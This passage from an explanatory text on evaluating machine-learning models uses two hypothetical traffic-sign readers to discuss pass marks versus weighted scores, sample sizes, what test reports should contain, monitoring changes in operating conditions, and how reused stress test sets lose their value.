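The pass rule limits failures to 3% overall and 15% in each condition. A has almost no chance of passing, because it misreads 40% of foggy signs. B meets every limit, but the carmaker still has to show that it does. If B failed on one of the ten foggy photographs in a proportional sample of 1,000, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate in fog would be about 39%, far above the 15% limit. With 200 foggy photographs, the tester could accept up to 21 failures, and B would have about a 65% chance of passing that part of the rule. With about 400, the chance would rise to nearly 90%.

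The difference in the operational failure rate is far harder to establish. With a separate random sample for each model, the carmaker would need about 125,000 photographs per model for an 80% chance of showing that A's rate of 1.75% is lower than B's 1.90%. Fifty foggy photographs per model would usually be enough to show that B is better in fog. B seems clearly the better choice, because its advantage in fog is large and easy to measure, while A's advantage in the operational failure rate is too small to detect on most test budgets.

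The carmaker might also avoid choosing between A and B. With the fog detector described earlier, which recognises 95% of foggy photographs and wrongly tags 2% of the rest, the car could use B whenever the detector tags a photograph as foggy and A otherwise. The operational failure rate would be about 1.5%, lower than for either model alone, and the failure rate in fog would be 11.5%. But this assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of the models' mistakes. If the detector misses the foggy photographs that A is most likely to get wrong, the real failure rates will be higher, so the carmaker would have to test the combined system as a new model.

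### Separate pass marks or one weighted score

Instead of setting separate pass marks, testers can add up the failure rates into a single score, weighting each rate by its condition's severity and share of use. They then choose the model with the lowest score.

The case for a single score is that pass marks can reject a very good model for a narrow miss. Suppose model C fails on 2.9% of signs in every condition, while model D fails on 0.5% in clear weather, 1% in night rain and 16% in fog. C meets every limit. D misses the fog limit by one percentage point, although its operational failure rate is 0.70%, less than a quarter of C's. D would also do less harm in total, unless a failure in fog did at least about 18 times as much harm as one elsewhere. A single score would account for both how often failures happen and how much harm they do. It would also give developers a reason to keep improving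 a model that already passes, whereas under the pass rule, cutting the failure rate in fog from 15% to 5% doesn't change the result.

With separate marks, nobody needs to know the weights exactly. A single score would select model A if the severity weight for fog were 1.4 and model B if it were 1.6, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could settle which weight is right. A developer who wants A to win has a reason to argue for 1.4. Separate marks also stop a supplier from offsetting dangerous failures in fog with small gains in clear weather.

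The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the US Department of Defense, says that balancing the results of tests with possibly competing objectives needs further study. In the meantime, a buyer can first use a few pass marks to exclude models that nobody should use, then rank the rest by a weighted score. The pass marks should be fairly loose, so that they exclude A but not D. A fog limit of 20% would do that, but the buyer has to choose it before seeing the results.

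A weighted score alone makes more sense when the harms add up, as when each misread invoice adds ten minutes to an office's work, but separate marks are better when one kind of failure could kill somebody.

### What the test report should contain

Anyone who relies on a test needs enough detail to redo the decision with different assumptions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues complain that developers have no standard way to communicate which tests a model passed and which it failed. Most model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, mainly give results on ordinary test data. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend adding results from a wider set of tests and an explanation of how the testers built that set.

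For model B, with 200 of 1,000 labels reserved for fog, the main results might look like this:

| Condition | Failures | Failure rate | 95% upper limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 10 of 656 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 15% |
| Night rain | 7 of 144 | 4.9% | 8.9% | 15% |
| Fog | 20 of 200 | 10.0% | 14.2% | 15% |
| Weighted by use | | 1.9% | 2.7% | 3% |

The table alone would leave a reader unable to tell when the result applies. The report should continue with something like this:

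> The weights of 90% clear weather, 9% night rain and 1% fog come from the fleet's log for January to December 2026. If fog made up 10% of driving, the estimated failure rate would be 2.7%. Testers chose the photographs at random within each condition. The rates above exclude 14 other failures that testers found by searching for difficult scenes. The testers did not test snow, dirty lenses, signs from outside Germany and Poland, or recovery after a disruption.

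Developers are probably most tempted to omit the list of untested conditions, but it is the only place where a reader can learn that the model has not been tested in snow. The second sentence lets a buyer on the coast use the result. A graph of the failure rate against the share of fog would be even better, because the size of the shift predicted performance well in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges, so a report that gives only the prompts leaves out much of what produced the score. If another language model judged the answers, the report should name it and state how often people agreed with its judgements.

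### Detecting a changed profile

A test result applies to the profile that the tester assumed, and profiles change. CNAS (2024) recommends testing military AI continually. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares robustness in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current products, to monitoring a moving system instead of certifying a fixed one.

For named conditions, the tester can keep counting how often each one occurs. Suppose the carmaker checks the weather on 2,000 randomly chosen trips a month. If fog still affects 1% of trips, the carmaker should expect about 20 foggy trips a month, and would see 32 or more in fewer than 1% of months. If fog has become twice as common, it would see at least 32 in about nine months out of ten. A count of 32 is therefore a reasonable threshold for an alarm. The expected count has to vary with the season, or normal autumn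 fog will set off the alarm every November.

The amount of change that matters depends on the model. A exceeds the 3% overall limit once fog reaches about 4.2% of driving, while B stays within it until almost 14%. A carmaker that uses A therefore has to monitor the share of driving in fog much more closely, which is another disadvantage of a model that performs very poorly in one condition.

Counting can't reveal a condition that nobody has named, but the classifier described earlier, which tries to tell test photographs from field photographs, can help. Neither method detects a change in the failure rate within a condition, for example because the fog is thicker or the authorities have redesigned a sign. To detect such a change, someone has to label new photographs. If the carmaker labels 50 foggy ones every quarter and raises an alarm at ten or more failures, model B would cause a false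 alarm in about 2.5% of quarters. If its failure rate in fog rose from 10% to 25%, the alarm would go off in 84% of quarters.

The model's behaviour can also change the profile. Suppose drivers notice that model A misreads signs in fog, and half of them switch it off in those conditions. Fog then makes up only about 0.5% of the inputs, and the measured failure rate falls from 1.75% to about 1.56%, even though the model has not improved. The carmaker should therefore record when drivers switch the system off, as well as what happens while it is on.

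If only the frequencies of the conditions have changed, the tester can reweight the old results, provided each condition had enough labels. If the failure rates may have changed, for example because of a new camera or model version, the tester needs to run new tests. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) warns that developers who update the training data without thoroughly testing the retrained model may introduce instabilities or unintended changes. After retraining, the tester should repeat both kinds of test, because retraining that improves a model's performance in fog can worsen it in clear weather, as happened with model B.

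### When a stress case becomes ordinary

An input belongs in the stress set while nobody knows how often it occurs. Once it turns up regularly in the field, the tester can estimate its frequency and add it to the representative sample. For example, when the carmaker starts selling cars in a snowy region, snow should become a fourth condition with its own share of use, labels and pass mark.

The new condition needs a fresh random sample of snowy driving, because the old hand-picked photographs would overstate the failure rate. The photographs can stay in the stress set to check that a later version of the model hasn't become worse.

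Very rare cases give little statistical reason to hurry. A condition that makes up 0.1% of driving can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the operational failure rate, even if the model always fails in it. Severity may be a better reason. If the rare case is a temporary stop sign at a level crossing, the buyer may want a separate failure limit for it, however rarely it occurs.

### How a stress set wears out

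A stress set becomes less informative each time a developer uses it to improve the model, most directly when the model is trained on it. After enough training on the same 200 foggy photographs, a model may read them all correctly because it has memorised them, but still fail on a new foggy sign. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore recommend a final evaluation on a test set that matches the model's intended use and is independent of the generated tests developers use for repairs. Zhang and colleagues followed a similar rule when comparing selection methods, measuring each retrained model only on inputs not used in its retraining.

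Repeated testing can let a model that should fail pass, even if nobody trains on the photographs. A model just over the fog limit has at most a 5% chance of passing one test. If the carmaker tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same photographs, so the real chance is probably lower, but the developer also learns from each attempt which photographs the model fails on.

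A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk of passing a bad model by the number of attempts. With 20 attempts, the permitted risk for each version would be 0.25%, and the tester could accept at most 16 failures among 200 foggy photographs instead of 21. This keeps the overall risk below 5% if every attempt uses new photographs. If the attempts reuse the same photographs, the correction works only if the developer doesn't see the results until the end.

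When developers use a test set only to select models, it can take a long time to become unreliable. Results on the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed little sign that a decade of comparisons had fitted models to the old images. But the original set was very large and covered ordinary photographs. A stress set of a few hundred failures is much smaller, so models may become fitted to it sooner.

The carmaker can keep the stress set useful for longer by splitting it. Developers use one part to find and repair failures, and a separate evaluator keeps the other part hidden from them for acceptance tests. The evaluator should report only a pass or a fail each time, because developers could use a list of the misread photographs to decide what to repair. After a few tests, the evaluator can release the hidden part for training and collect a new one.

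The tester can check whether a set has already worn out by collecting new photographs in the same way and comparing the results. If the model fails on 2% of the old foggy photographs and 10% of 200 new ones, the old set no longer measures how well the model reads signs in fog.
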